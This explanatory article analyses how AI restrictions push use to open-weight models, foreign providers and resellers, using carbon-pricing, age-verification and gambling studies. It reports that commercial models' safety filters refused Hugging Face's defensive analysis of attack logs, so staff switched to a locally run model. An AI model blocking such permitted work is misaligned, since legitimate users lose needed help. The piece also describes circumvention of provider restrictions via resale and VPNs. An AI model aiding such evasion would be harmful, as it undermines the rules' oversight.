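# Leakage of AI use to unregulated providers and jurisdictions

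## What leakage is and why gross and net effects differ

In AI regulation, leakage is AI use that a restriction pushes beyond its reach instead of stopping. A government may order a company to stop serving certain customers, or a few companies may refuse certain requests, while other companies and countries carry on as before. Some users then give up, but others switch to another model or find another way to reach the original one, and any harm their use might do continues. The term comes from climate economics, where it refers to emissions that rise abroad when one country cuts its own.

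In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was investigating an intrusion into its systems and wanted a language model to go through the attacker's logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on their own machines to do the analysis.

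The move did no harm. The work was defensive, and the move also kept the credentials in the logs on Hugging Face's computers. But someone who saw only Anthropic's side would count a batch of suspicious requests that its filters had stopped, and would not know that another model then handled the same material. An attacker could do the same. Hugging Face did not know which model its own attacker had used, and said that no usage policy had held the attacker back.

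A unilateral rule is a restriction that one jurisdiction or some providers adopt while others are not bound by it. An export ban and a company's own filters are both examples.

A move counts as leakage only if the rule caused it. When the head of Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of the company's traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek to save money, as TechCentral.ie reports, that was ordinary competition. Output from DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $50 from Fable 5, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. With a price gap that large, some customers would leave even without a rule. Resources for the Future, in *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, similarly warns that factories move abroad for many reasons unrelated to climate policy. Leakage therefore has to be measured against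 what would have happened without the rule, which is harder to establish than what happened the month before.

### What becomes of earlier use

The most useful way of sorting the responses comes from a study of pornography. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, looked at American state laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages, and divided the time that people had spent on such sites before the laws into four parts. The division carries over to AI:

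- Unreached use was already at providers the rule does not bind in practice. A law may cover a foreign company on paper, but if nobody can enforce it there, the company's customers notice no change.
- Circumvention is continued use of the restricted provider by a user who hides location or identity.
- Substitution is a move from a restricted provider to one the rule does not bind.
- Cessation is use that ends and does not reappear elsewhere.

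Circumvention and substitution both count as leakage, as Brown and colleagues treat them. Use that was already outside the rule's reach does not, because the rule did not cause it. Such use still limits how much effect to expect, since if it makes up half of all use, even a rule with no leakage affects only the other half.

An analysis of AI rules also needs a category for use that stays with the same provider and complies with the rule. This category hardly arose with the adult sites. Pornhub, the largest of them, blocked everyone in most of the states with age-check laws, and the study counts the few people who lawfully passed an age check at other sites as circumventers. Many AI rules, however, change a service without closing it. The provider adds a filter or an identity check, most customers accept it, and each hour of their use becomes somewhat less dangerous. A good part of a rule's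 benefit can come from these customers, whom measures of leakage leave out.

### Where the use goes

Leaked AI use has three main destinations.

- Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor a government can easily withdraw them, as PYMNTS, in *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, notes.
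- Foreign providers run models on their own computers and sell access from a country where the rule has no force. Some of them advertise this, and Lawfare quotes the Japanese lab Sakana promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".
- Resold access is use of the restricted provider's own model through a middleman, who holds an account and sells the use on. The customers are people whom the provider does not serve, for instance in China, where according to Gordon neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models.

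The same model can count as two kinds of destination for leakage. Someone who pays Z.ai to run GLM-5.2 is using a foreign provider, while Hugging Face, which ran the model itself, used it as an open-weight model. Resale overlaps with circumvention, since the reseller provides access to the restricted model and hides the user's identity.

The destinations differ most in who can still notice misuse. A foreign provider can still read requests and close accounts if it chooses to or its government requires it to. When access is resold, the original developer's filters still apply to each request, but the developer no longer knows who sent it. With a downloaded model, there may be nobody except the user who sees how it is used.

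Unregulated destinations can also come under regulation later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article about countries that depend on American models, describes open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones, which only the developer can run or license. It adds that the hedge weakens if the United States also starts to regulate which foreign open-weight models its firms and allies may use. A later rule can therefore stop leakage that an earlier one allowed, at least among people who obey it.

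### Harm at the destination

Assessing leakage requires comparing harm as well as counting units of use, because an hour with one model may be far more dangerous than an hour with another. Relative harm is the expected harm per unit of use at the destination divided by the expected harm per unit at the restricted provider before the rule. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If relative harm is 1, a user who moves is as dangerous as before. If it is below 1, the move reduces expected harm per unit of use, even though the rule no longer covers the user.

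Criminologists have long distinguished between more and less harmful displacement, the shift in crime that follows a police crackdown. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement "benign" when the resulting crime does less harm, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" when it does more. It also describes the opposite of displacement, in which crime falls in places the police did not target. The counterpart for AI is negative leakage, in which a rule reduces harmful activity outside its reach.

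For AI, there are reasons to expect relative harm either below or above 1. It could be below 1 because weaker models are less help to criminals, and the models outside a rule's reach are often weaker. The gap isn't large, though. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Relative harm could be above 1 because the destination may have poorer safeguards or none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on open-weight models themselves would move the security problem to less visible and less governable places without solving it, because weights are files and spread like encryption software rather than centrifuges. That is a good reason to expect leakage, most of it unseen, but it doesn't establish how harmful the leaked use is.

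The reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin is a case where harm from a substitute drug cancelled the whole gain. In August 2010, a version that was harder to abuse replaced the original. Evans and colleagues, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising that month and heroin deaths began to climb the next, growing faster in places where heroin and opioids had already been easier to get. They found one additional heroin death for each opioid death prevented, so combined deaths did not fall, even though the reformulation would have looked successful to anyone counting only prescription opioid deaths.

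### The formula

Gross risk reduction is the fall in expected harm at the providers the rule binds, counted alone. Net risk reduction is the fall in expected harm everywhere, after adding the harm from leaked use. In words:

net reduction = gross reduction − (units of leaked use × harm per unit at the destination)

With N for the net reduction, G for the gross reduction, U for the units of leaked use and h for the harm per unit at the destination, this is

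N = G − (U × h)

If the use moves to several destinations, each has its own U and h, and one subtracts all the products. Carbon-credit accounting already makes a similar subtraction. IPAM's *Leakage or escape* explains that when a project under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism causes extra emissions outside its boundary, they are deducted from the credits it earns.

The leakage rate is the increase in activity outside the rule's reach divided by the decrease inside it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) uses the same ratio for carbon dioxide. One can compute the rate from amounts of use or from expected harm. The version based on harm, called risk-weighted leakage, is the leaked harm (U × h) divided by the gross reduction in harm (G), and only this version can be used to judge directly whether the rule reduced expected harm overall. At 100% the net reduction is zero,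 and above 100% the rule has increased expected harm.

G is by far the easiest quantity in the formula to observe, because regulated providers keep records and often have to report them. Other people hold the information about U and h. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made this point about Anthropic's report on a year of misuse of its models. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own models, and more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched, so the figures probably understate the most capable attackers' activity.

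### A worked example

A hypothetical rule requires the AI providers in one country to add safeguards. Before the rule, their customers account for 100 units of use, each with an expected harm of 1. Under the rule, 60 units stay with these providers, and the safeguards cut the expected harm to 0.7 per unit. Of the other 40 units, 10 end and 30 move elsewhere, where the expected harm is 1.5 per unit.

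Harm at the bound providers falls from 100 to 42 (60 × 0.7), so the gross reduction is 58. The leaked harm is 45 (30 × 1.5), so the net reduction is 13 (58 − 45). The leakage rate is 75% by use (30 of the 40 units that left) and about 78% by harm (45 of 58).

The net reduction of 13 combines three changes. Harm fell by 18 among the users who stayed, because each of their 60 units now does 0.3 less harm. It fell by another 10 because 10 units ended. It rose by 15 because each of the 30 units that moved now does 0.5 more harm. If the safeguards had done nothing for the users who stayed, harm would have risen by 5 overall.

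Suppose an analyst had forecast the rule's effect by assuming that nobody would move. All 100 units would stay and each would be 0.3 less harmful, for a reduction of 30. A year later, the analyst finds a reduction of 58 in the bound providers' records and wrongly concludes that the rule has worked almost twice as well as expected, when it has worked less than half as well. Every customer who leaves adds to the gross reduction, whatever they do next, so a rule that drives customers away looks better in these records than one that keeps them. Brown and colleagues similarly warn that an analyst who looked only at Pornhub would overstate how much the laws on adult sites had reduced consumption.

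The formula counts only harm. The ten units that ended might have included useful work like Hugging Face's log analysis, and the 13 does not account for that loss.

The table illustrates two conclusions that follow from the example above. Its first column is that example, and the other two columns change only the numbers for the 40 units that leave.

| | Worked example | High leakage, useful rule | Low leakage, harmful rule |
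|---|---|---|---|
| Units that reappear elsewhere, of 40 that leave | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Harm per unit at the destination | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Gross reduction | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Leaked harm | 45 | 19 | 80 |
| Net reduction | 13 | 39 | −22 |
| Leakage rate by use | 75% | 95% | 20% |
| Leakage rate by harm | 78% | 33% | 138% |

A rule can be useful even if its leakage rate is high. In the middle column, nearly everyone who leaves finds another model, but that model is weak, so the rule removes three times as much harm as in the original example. Such a rule may still be hard to defend in public. Resources for the Future imagines a climate policy that cuts emissions by 100 tons in one country while they rise by 95 tons in another. It judges that policymakers would be unlikely to want this policy, even though total emissions fall by five tons.

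A rule can have a low leakage rate and still increase total harm. In the last column, four in five of the units that leave stop entirely, but the remaining eight move to a service with no safeguards and cause ten times as much harm as before. Whether tenfold is realistic depends on which model the users find and who they are. People who make the effort to find one may not be average users, which estimates with several user groups can take into account. With 30 units moving, as in the original example, a relative harm of only about 1.9 is enough to eliminate the net reduction.

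## Carbon pricing: leakage predicted and leakage observed

Economists have studied carbon leakage for decades and measure it with the leakage rate described above. Much of the evidence concerns emissions trading systems, in which a government caps the total emissions of a group of firms and issues permits that the firms can trade. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reports that 38 such systems were operating in 2025 and covered about 23% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Many firms inside a system therefore compete with firms outside it.

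### The channels

Chen and colleagues sort leakage into five channels, the most familiar of which is competitiveness. A carbon price makes steel or cement more expensive to produce, and producers who do not pay it take some of the market. Firms may also build their next plant abroad, which economists call investment leakage. *Optimal unilateral climate policy with carbon leakage* (Kruse-Andersen and Sørensen, 2025) similarly distinguishes firms that relocate from firms that stay but lose market share. In AI, substitution corresponds to lost market share, and a developer could relocate by moving its company or its data centres to a country with laxer rules.

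Energy prices can cause leakage even when no factory moves. If one region burns less coal, oil and gas, the world price of these fuels falls and other regions burn more. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2021) point out in *Carbon Leakage in a Small Open Economy* that this effect can matter even for a small country, because the small change it makes to the price applies to a huge world market. The closest equivalent in AI is the price of computing capacity. If a rule reduced use at the providers it covers, they would need fewer chips and data centres, and other providers could rent the spare capacity more cheaply. This would help only providers that are short of capacity, so it would make no difference to someone who runs a small open-weight model on a computer they already own.

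Technology can reduce leakage and even make it negative. A carbon price enlarges the market for clean and energy-saving equipment, so firms develop better versions, which factories in countries without a carbon price also buy. Beck and colleagues cite simulations by Gerlagh and Kuik in which this effect lowered the leakage rate of an EU policy from 10% to 3%, and to below zero when the technology spread easily enough. The counterpart in AI would be a safeguard that providers bound by a rule develop to comply with it and that other developers then copy. The incentive to copy is weaker in AI, because efficient equipment saves its buyer fuel, while a misuse filter costs money to run and turns some customers away. A provider outside the rule has little reason to adopt one unless its customers, investors or government want it.

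The income channel has no real counterpart in AI restrictions. Carbon pricing can lower incomes and shift demand towards cleaner goods across a whole economy, and economists disagree about whether this raises or lowers emissions elsewhere. A restriction on some uses of AI is unlikely to change national income enough to affect how people in other countries misuse AI.

Internal leakage happens through gaps in a scheme's own coverage. If a carbon price applies only to firms above a certain size, production can shift to smaller and dirtier firms in the same industry. AI rules with size thresholds have the same weakness. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the computing power that developers use in high-stakes training runs, and warns that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold.

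### What the models predict

For their review, Chen and colleagues searched two databases in May 2024 for English-language articles on emissions trading and leakage, and kept 79 studies. Forty-one forecast leakage with economic models, and 38 looked for it in data from actual schemes. They dropped 15 of the 38 because of likely bias, for example from a poorly chosen control group. They kept all 41 modelling studies because there is no standard test of quality for them.

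Twenty-five of the modelling studies gave leakage rates that could be compared, ranging from −8.25% to 90% with a mean of 27.27%. At the mean rate, a scheme that cut domestic emissions by 100 tonnes would cut global emissions by about 73 tonnes, but Chen and colleagues caution against applying the mean to any particular scheme.

They also ran a regression on 217 estimates from these studies to find out why the rates differ so much. The predicted rate was 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional tenth of global emissions that a scheme covered, because emissions had fewer places to move. It also matters which countries join. In one model they cite, leakage through competitiveness from an EU policy fell from 28% to 3% if China took part. The AI equivalent of coverage is the share of capable providers that a rule binds, and the Chinese example suggests a single large holdout could account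 for most of the leakage.

Measures against leakage, such as charges on imports, lowered the predicted rate by about 9 points. The level of the carbon price hardly mattered.

The type of model affected estimated leakage rates more than either the carbon price or the measures against leakage did. Computable general equilibrium models, which simulate all the markets in an economy together, gave rates 17 points lower than other models, many of which cover only energy or a single heavy industry. An earlier review, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013), found the opposite, with general equilibrium models giving rates 6 points higher. Branger and Quirion suggested that this was because these models include leakage through fuel prices, which most single-industry models leave out. Neither review included many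 models of other types, so the disagreement may be due to which ones happened to be in the sample.

### Border adjustments

Branger and Quirion were most interested in the border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports for the carbon emitted in producing them. Some versions also refund the carbon price on exports. Their review covered 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies from 2004 to 2012. The mean leakage rate was 14% without an adjustment and 6% with one. After allowing for other differences between the scenarios, they found that the adjustment lowers the rate by about 6 percentage points. Some leakage remained in most of the general equilibrium models, probably because a charge on imports doesn't stop fuel from getting cheaper abroad.

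In 2023 the EU adopted a border adjustment that covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen (Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, 2024, *The European Union's CBAM*). Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023, and the law made them liable to pay from 2026. The charge rises as European producers lose their free permits, which end by the close of 2034. Mehling and colleagues doubt that the adjustment will reduce leakage much, but they credit it with pushing some of the EU's trading partners towards their own carbon pricing.

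In AI the equivalent would be a rule that binds every provider with customers in a country, wherever the provider is based. If the country could enforce the rule, domestic customers could not avoid it by switching to a foreign service. The rule would miss people who download a model and run it themselves, because downloads do not go through customs. Customers in other countries could also still switch from the country's own providers to providers the rule does not bind.

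### What happened under actual schemes

Chen and colleagues grouped the observational studies by what the researchers had tracked, and computed an average effect for each group.

| What the researchers tracked | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between American states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
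| Emissions moved between parts of the same firm | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the scheme | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

A positive number suggests leakage, and an interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no leakage. The numbers are not leakage rates, and their sizes are not comparable across rows because the studies measured different things.

Carbon pricing seems to have caused almost no leakage in goods. Most of these studies cover the early years of the EU's emissions trading system, and only one found any leakage, which was small.

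The electricity result is larger but uncertain. California and a group of north-eastern states put a carbon price on power generation, but their utilities could buy power from neighbouring states that had no such price. Chen and colleagues separated the fuels and found a small but statistically significant rise in coal-fired generation outside the regulated states (0.05). The rise in other generation, much of it from gas, was bigger on average (0.39), but its interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.83.

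Studies disagree about leakage within firms. Companies in China's pilot schemes shifted emissions to sister companies that the schemes did not cover, while researchers found no significant shift within multinationals under the EU system. Firms in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated facilities as well as their regulated ones, which is negative leakage.

The firmest evidence of leakage comes from investment. China's pilot carbon-pricing schemes drove investment to places outside the schemes within about three years, even though the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. Studies of European firms found a stronger effect in industries that need less capital or can move easily. This finding matters for AI because moving is even easier there.

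### Why forecasts and observations differ

The schemes that researchers could observe were mostly mild. For years the EU gave vulnerable industries most of their permits for free, and permits were cheap. Beck and colleagues note that, according to one study of the period, the system's direct cost to most sectors was negative because firms could sell their free permits. Such a scheme gives a factory little reason to leave. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative leakage estimates of 25–30% or much higher for European steel. The lack of observed leakage in goods does not refute these estimates, since the conditions were different.

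Models and observational studies also cover different kinds of leakage. A model can include the effect of a fall in the world oil price on fuel use in India, which a researcher with data on European factories cannot observe. But many modellers assume that capital cannot move between countries, which excludes investment leakage, the kind with the firmest evidence. Forecasts can therefore be too low as well as too high.

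Recessions, electricity prices and changes in demand have so far affected trade more than permit prices have, so a modest effect from permit prices can go undetected.

Two studies that Beck and colleagues describe avoided some of these problems, and both point to substantial leakage. Fowlie and Reguant used changes in energy prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax on American manufacturing, and their median estimate of leakage was 46% without measures to prevent it. Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, cut their domestic emissions by 7%, but their carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making their imports, did not change.

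Likewise, if few customers leave an AI provider after it adds a light identity check, that is only weak evidence that few would leave after a ban.

### Denmark and the waterbed effect

Some of the highest forecasts are for small countries. In a 2020 draft of their study, Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart simulated a Danish tax on greenhouse gases and obtained a leakage rate of about 70%, compared with 10–30% in most models of large countries and coalitions. EU climate policies, rather than Denmark's size and dependence on trade, accounted for most of this leakage. When the researchers removed those policies from the model, the rate fell to 20%, and most of the drop was due to the EU's emissions trading system.

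The EU Emissions Trading System limits the combined emissions of power plants and heavy industry across member countries. If a Danish tax makes Danish plants emit less, they need fewer permits. The permit price falls, and plants in other countries buy the permits and emit more. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Under a fixed limit, other plants in the system would eventually emit everything the Danish plants had saved.

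The limit is no longer completely fixed, because a 2018 reform allows the EU to cancel some surplus permits. Estimates of the waterbed effect depend heavily on how many it cancels. In the 2020 draft, 83% of a Danish cut under the system reappeared elsewhere in it. In the 2021 version, Beck and colleagues lowered this figure to 66% in the long run and 41% up to 2030. As a result, their estimate of the leakage rate for the whole tax fell from about 70% to 56% in the long run and 38% up to 2030. In the long-run case, Danish emissions fell by 8 million tonnes, while emissions rose by 3.3 million tonnes in the rest of the EU and 1.2 million tonnes outside it. Without EU policies, the leakage rate was 26%.

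No such cap limits AI use, so the Danish figure should not be applied to AI. But Christoph's permit scheme would create a cap. If several countries shared a fixed pool of computing permits and one country restricted its own developers further, developers in the other countries could buy the permits this freed up.

### When leakage raises total emissions

Leakage can be large enough that regulating some firms raises total emissions. Fowlie (2009), *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, analyses industries in which a regulator can reach only some of the polluting firms. The working paper, Fowlie (2007), describes a market where a few firms sell the same product and each emits a fixed amount per unit of output. The regulator makes some of them pay for their emissions, which raises their costs, so they produce less. The price of the product then rises,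 and the exempt firms produce more. Total output falls, but total emissions rise if the exempt firms emit enough more per unit than the regulated ones.

How dirty they need to be depends on how many there are. Fowlie assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. In that case, if n firms are exempt, they replace a share n/(n + 1) of the output that the regulated firms give up. Let r be the exempt firms' average emissions per unit divided by those of the regulated firms. If the regulated firms are all equally clean, Fowlie's condition for a rise in total emissions simplifies to

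r × n/(n + 1) > 1

A single exempt firm replaces half of the output that the regulated firm cuts, so total emissions rise only if the exempt firm emits more than twice as much per unit. Suppose the regulated firm emits 1 tonne per unit and cuts its output by 20 units, while the exempt firm emits 3 tonnes per unit and adds 10 units. Emissions fall by 20 tonnes at the first firm and rise by 30 at the second. Ten exempt firms together replace nearly all of the lost output, so the threshold drops to 1.1 times the regulated firm's emissions per unit.

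In AI terms, r is relative harm and n/(n + 1) is the leakage rate by use. Many AI rules bind companies that already have fairly good safeguards and face many competitors outside the rule, which is the risky combination in Fowlie's model. There are two reasons to expect a better result in practice. The competitors' AI models may be weaker, which lowers r. Regulated providers can also make each unit of use safer, whereas Fowlie's firms can only cut emissions by producing less.

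In Fowlie's own simulation of California's electricity market, total emissions still fell by about 3% when the carbon price exempted producers in other states, compared with 9–10% when it applied to all producers. The exempt producers' extra emissions offset 62–65% of the regulated producers' cuts. According to the abstract of a later version, Fowlie (2008), the exemption more than doubled the cost per tonne of emissions avoided. None of the leakage estimates without border adjustment that Branger and Quirion collected exceeded 41%, so a rate above 100%, which would mean a rise in total emissions, is possible but would be unusual for carbon.

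The model also implies that exempting cleaner firms can lower total emissions, because those firms then take business from dirtier competitors. By the same logic, an expensive AI rule might reduce harm more if it exempted providers with a good safety record.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever a factory emits it. Economists can therefore add up tonnes from different countries, and a leakage rate measured in tonnes also measures the leakage of harm. AI use has no unit that always does the same harm, so its leakage rate by use can differ from its leakage rate by harm.

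A unit of AI use is more like a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which causes more emissions at some power plants than at others. This comparison makes Fowlie's result useful here. But engineers can measure a power plant's emissions, and there is no equivalent measurement of the harm per request. Christoph favours regulating computing power because companies already track it, but concedes that "Compute is not harm".

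Relocating is also far cheaper for AI than for heavy industry. A steelmaker that wants to escape a carbon price has to build a new plant, which takes years, and the money already spent on the old one is a reason to stay. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and each copy can be copied again. Running the model still requires chips and electricity, and a business that has built its software around one provider has to do some work to switch, but these obstacles are small compared with building a steel plant. The near-zero leakage in traded goods is therefore a poor guide to AI. Electricity is a closer match because buyers can change suppliers without moving anything, and so are industries that relocate easily.

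Carbon is also a by-product that nobody wants, so a builder can use steel from a clean plant just as well as steel from a dirty one. But a fraudster who wants a model to write convincing scam messages is seeking what the rule forbids, so a provider that complies is of no use to him. Such users have the strongest reason to leave, and a leakage rate averaged over all customers can badly understate how much of the harm goes with them.

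## Adult websites and online gambling: two digital markets where leakage has been measured

Internet users can switch providers in seconds, far faster than a factory can move. Two online markets show how much leakage this can cause. In the United States, some of the largest pornography websites obeyed new age-check laws while their rivals ignored them. In the Netherlands, licensed gambling sites had to limit customers' deposits while illegal ones did not.

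### The American age-check laws

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect on 1 January 2023, and by the end of 2025 another 24 states had followed, most of them copying its wording. The laws apply to websites with a substantial share of pornographic content, usually a third or more. These sites must check that visitors are at least 18, for example by using a government identity document, or risk fines that can reach thousands of dollars a day.

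While Pornhub blocked nearly all of these states, XVideos and XNXX, the next largest free video sites, kept operating there without checking users' ages. Their owner is based in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether an American state could sue a foreign company. That cannot fully explain the difference, because Pornhub's owner is also foreign, based in Canada. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub blocked the states because it was the best-known site and had already been through a scandal over child sexual abuse videos. A famous AI company may likewise obey a rule that its less visible competitors can ignore.

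### How the researchers followed users

The market-research company Comscore recruits people to install a program that logs which websites they visit and for how long. Brown and colleagues used Comscore's 2022–2024 logs from about 550,000 American computers and phones.

The logs can reveal circumvention, which most web statistics miss. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites record the server's location instead of the user's. Comscore's program runs on the user's device, and Comscore assigns each device to the area where its owner lives. It therefore still counts a Texan who reaches Pornhub through a server in another state as a Texas user.

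Fifteen states came under restrictions early enough for the study, on different dates between January 2023 and November 2024. For each state, the researchers followed devices from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. They compared the change in use with the change over the same weeks in states that had no block, or none yet. This removes the effect of nationwide events such as holidays. It still assumes that use in the two groups of states would otherwise have moved in parallel. Use did move nearly in parallel before the blocks, and the difference for Pornhub was only 0.05 minutes a week.

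They counted from the week Pornhub blocked access in a state, which was not always when the state's law took effect. The Texas law dates from September 2023, but Pornhub blocked access there only in March 2024, after a court fight. An analyst who counted from the date of the law would have treated six months of ordinary use as a response to it.

### Where the time went

Before the blocks, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. The average is low partly because two thirds of the devices never visited such sites. The researchers classed a site as complying if it restricted access in any way in states with a law. Of the 4.68 minutes, 2.39 went to complying sites and the rest already went to sites that ignored the laws.

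| What became of the time | Minutes per week | Share of all use | Share of earlier use at complying sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached use | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Circumvention | 1.41 | 31% | 59% |
| Substitution | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Cessation | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

The percentages are those that Brown and colleagues report, and a few differ slightly from what the rounded minutes would give.

Time spent on adult sites fell by only about a tenth. Across all adult sites, including more than 200,000 small ones, it fell by 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. Use that the laws did not reach limited their effect more than any reaction by users did.

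Nearly all the substitution went to XVideos and XNXX, and the researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites. Users had no need to look beyond these two large, familiar alternatives. This case gives little support to the fear that restrictions drive users to the worst sites on the internet.

The circumvention figure is less certain than the others because the logs do not directly record VPN use. Brown and colleagues infer it from time spent on Pornhub in states that Pornhub had blocked. Some of that time must have been spent reading the block notice. They think this was a small part, because people would soon have stopped opening a site they knew was blocked, and the time still spent on the site did not decline.

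The cessation figure could also be too high because the table counts time that moved to TikTok and Reddit as cessation. Both sites carry some adult content, and time spent on them seems to have risen after the blocks. The estimates are imprecise, and even at face value the increase accounts for less than half of the lost time.

The measurements also cover only eight weeks. Total use fell by 0.21 minutes in the first month and 0.50 in the second, so measuring only the first month would have understated the effect. Over a year, more people might learn to get around a block, or the habit might fade.

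### One set of data, several leakage rates

If only substitution counts as leakage, the leakage rate is 50%. Time at the complying sites fell by 0.98 minutes, from 2.39 to 1.41, while time at other sites rose by 0.49 minutes. People who circumvented the block do not affect this calculation, because they kept using the complying sites.

But they did escape the rule. If circumvention also counts as leakage, 1.90 of the 2.39 minutes leaked, a rate of 79%. This figure is better for judging a law that was meant to affect everyone using the complying sites.

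Both rates describe the same result, since 50% of 0.98 minutes and 21% of 2.39 minutes are each about 0.49 minutes of use that stopped. A reader who saw that half of the use leaked and mistakenly applied that share to all 2.39 minutes would conclude that about 1.2 minutes had stopped, more than twice the true figure.

A state official who relied on Pornhub's own records would be further off. Those records show VPN users as visitors from somewhere else, so traffic from the blocked state would drop to almost nothing and the block would look like a complete success. An AI company that blocks a country has the same problem, because its traffic from that country will fall close to zero whether people give up or hide their location.

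The split also depends on how a rule works. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, favours a system in which a phone or computer confirms its user's age when it is set up and passes this on to adult sites, whether or not the user has a VPN. Brown and colleagues expect that this could reduce circumvention but would not stop anyone from switching to a site that ignores the law. If it ended circumvention completely, and people who had used VPNs then split between substitution and cessation in the same proportions as others had, cessation would rise to about 1.2 minutes, or a quarter of all use. That estimate is probably too high, because people who had gone to the trouble of using a VPN would be more likely than others to look for another site.

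### Why search data cannot give a leakage rate

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. The researchers used states without age-check laws to estimate how popular each term would have been without them in states that passed one. Three months after a law, searches for the main complying site were 51% lower than this estimate, while searches for a large rival that did not comply were 48.1% higher and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher. The researchers registered their method in advance and got similar results from many variants of the analysis.

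The directions agree with what Brown and colleagues found. The percentages can't show what share of the lost searches moved to the rival, because that depends on how many searches each site started with, and Google Trends publishes only a relative index. The rival's gain would equal 94% of the complying site's loss (48.1 divided by 51) if the two sites had started with equal numbers of searches, but only about 9% if the rival had started with a tenth as many.

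In the device logs, time on Pornhub fell 54% and time on XVideos rose 33%. Dividing the second percentage by the first gives 61%, but this overstates XVideos's gain relative to Pornhub's loss, because XVideos was the smaller site. XVideos gained 0.32 minutes and Pornhub lost 0.76, so the correct ratio is 42%.

It is even harder to estimate VPN use from searches for VPNs. One search may lead to years of use, and people who already had a VPN have no reason to search for one. Google also infers location from the connection, so when somebody in Utah uses a VPN to search for Pornhub, the search can be counted in another state. Some of the 51% fall may therefore come from people who kept searching but hid their location.

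Lang and colleagues checked their measure against website traffic estimates and found that the two moved closely together. Searches are therefore a reasonable way to see quickly whether a site is gaining or losing visitors. Similarly, a reported jump in VPN downloads after an AI company leaves a country is a sign of circumvention, but it does not measure how much of the earlier use continues.

### Who is missing from the panel

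The laws aim to protect minors, but every member of the Comscore panel is an adult. Brown and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence about teenagers, and what they found was mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them turned to VPNs. But desktop use fell more in homes with children than in homes without, and some of that use was probably the children's. Total use fell by no more than 15% in any group the researchers examined.

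Comscore does not record private browsing, which many people use to visit such sites. Private browsing does not hide a user's location from a website, so it does not get around a block, and the researchers saw no sign that people turned to privacy tools after the laws. The omission therefore understates total use but need not distort the comparison between states, though it could if people who browse privately respond differently to the laws. Desktop computers also make up 87% of the panel, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices.

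Among devices in the study that visited adult sites at all, the top third by time spent accounted for about 95% of the total. They averaged 36.8 minutes a week, compared with 0.13 for the bottom third. The leakage rates above therefore mostly describe the behaviour of heavy users, and a rate that counted people instead of minutes could be very different.

### Dutch limits on gambling deposits

Gambling regulators have a reason to track heavy users separately, because these users tend to lose the most. Regulators also publish a measure that most other fields lack, the channelisation rate, which is the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators. It can be measured by the number of players or by the money they lose, which the industry calls gross gaming revenue (stakes minus prizes).

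The Netherlands has licensed online casinos and bookmakers since October 2021. *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), a paper from the Dutch gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, describes how the country tightened its rules in October 2024. A player who wants a deposit limit above €350 a month must now contact the operator first. If a player's deposits minus withdrawals exceed €700 in a month, the operator should normally block further deposits until the next month, unless it can assume the player can afford the losses. For young adults, the thresholds are €150 and €300.

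The rules cut the share of players on licensed sites who exceeded the €700 or €300 threshold from 9.7% to 3.8% in the first month and to 2.2% by March 2025. Accounts that lost more than €1,000 a month brought in 74% of the operators' revenue before the change and 21% afterwards.

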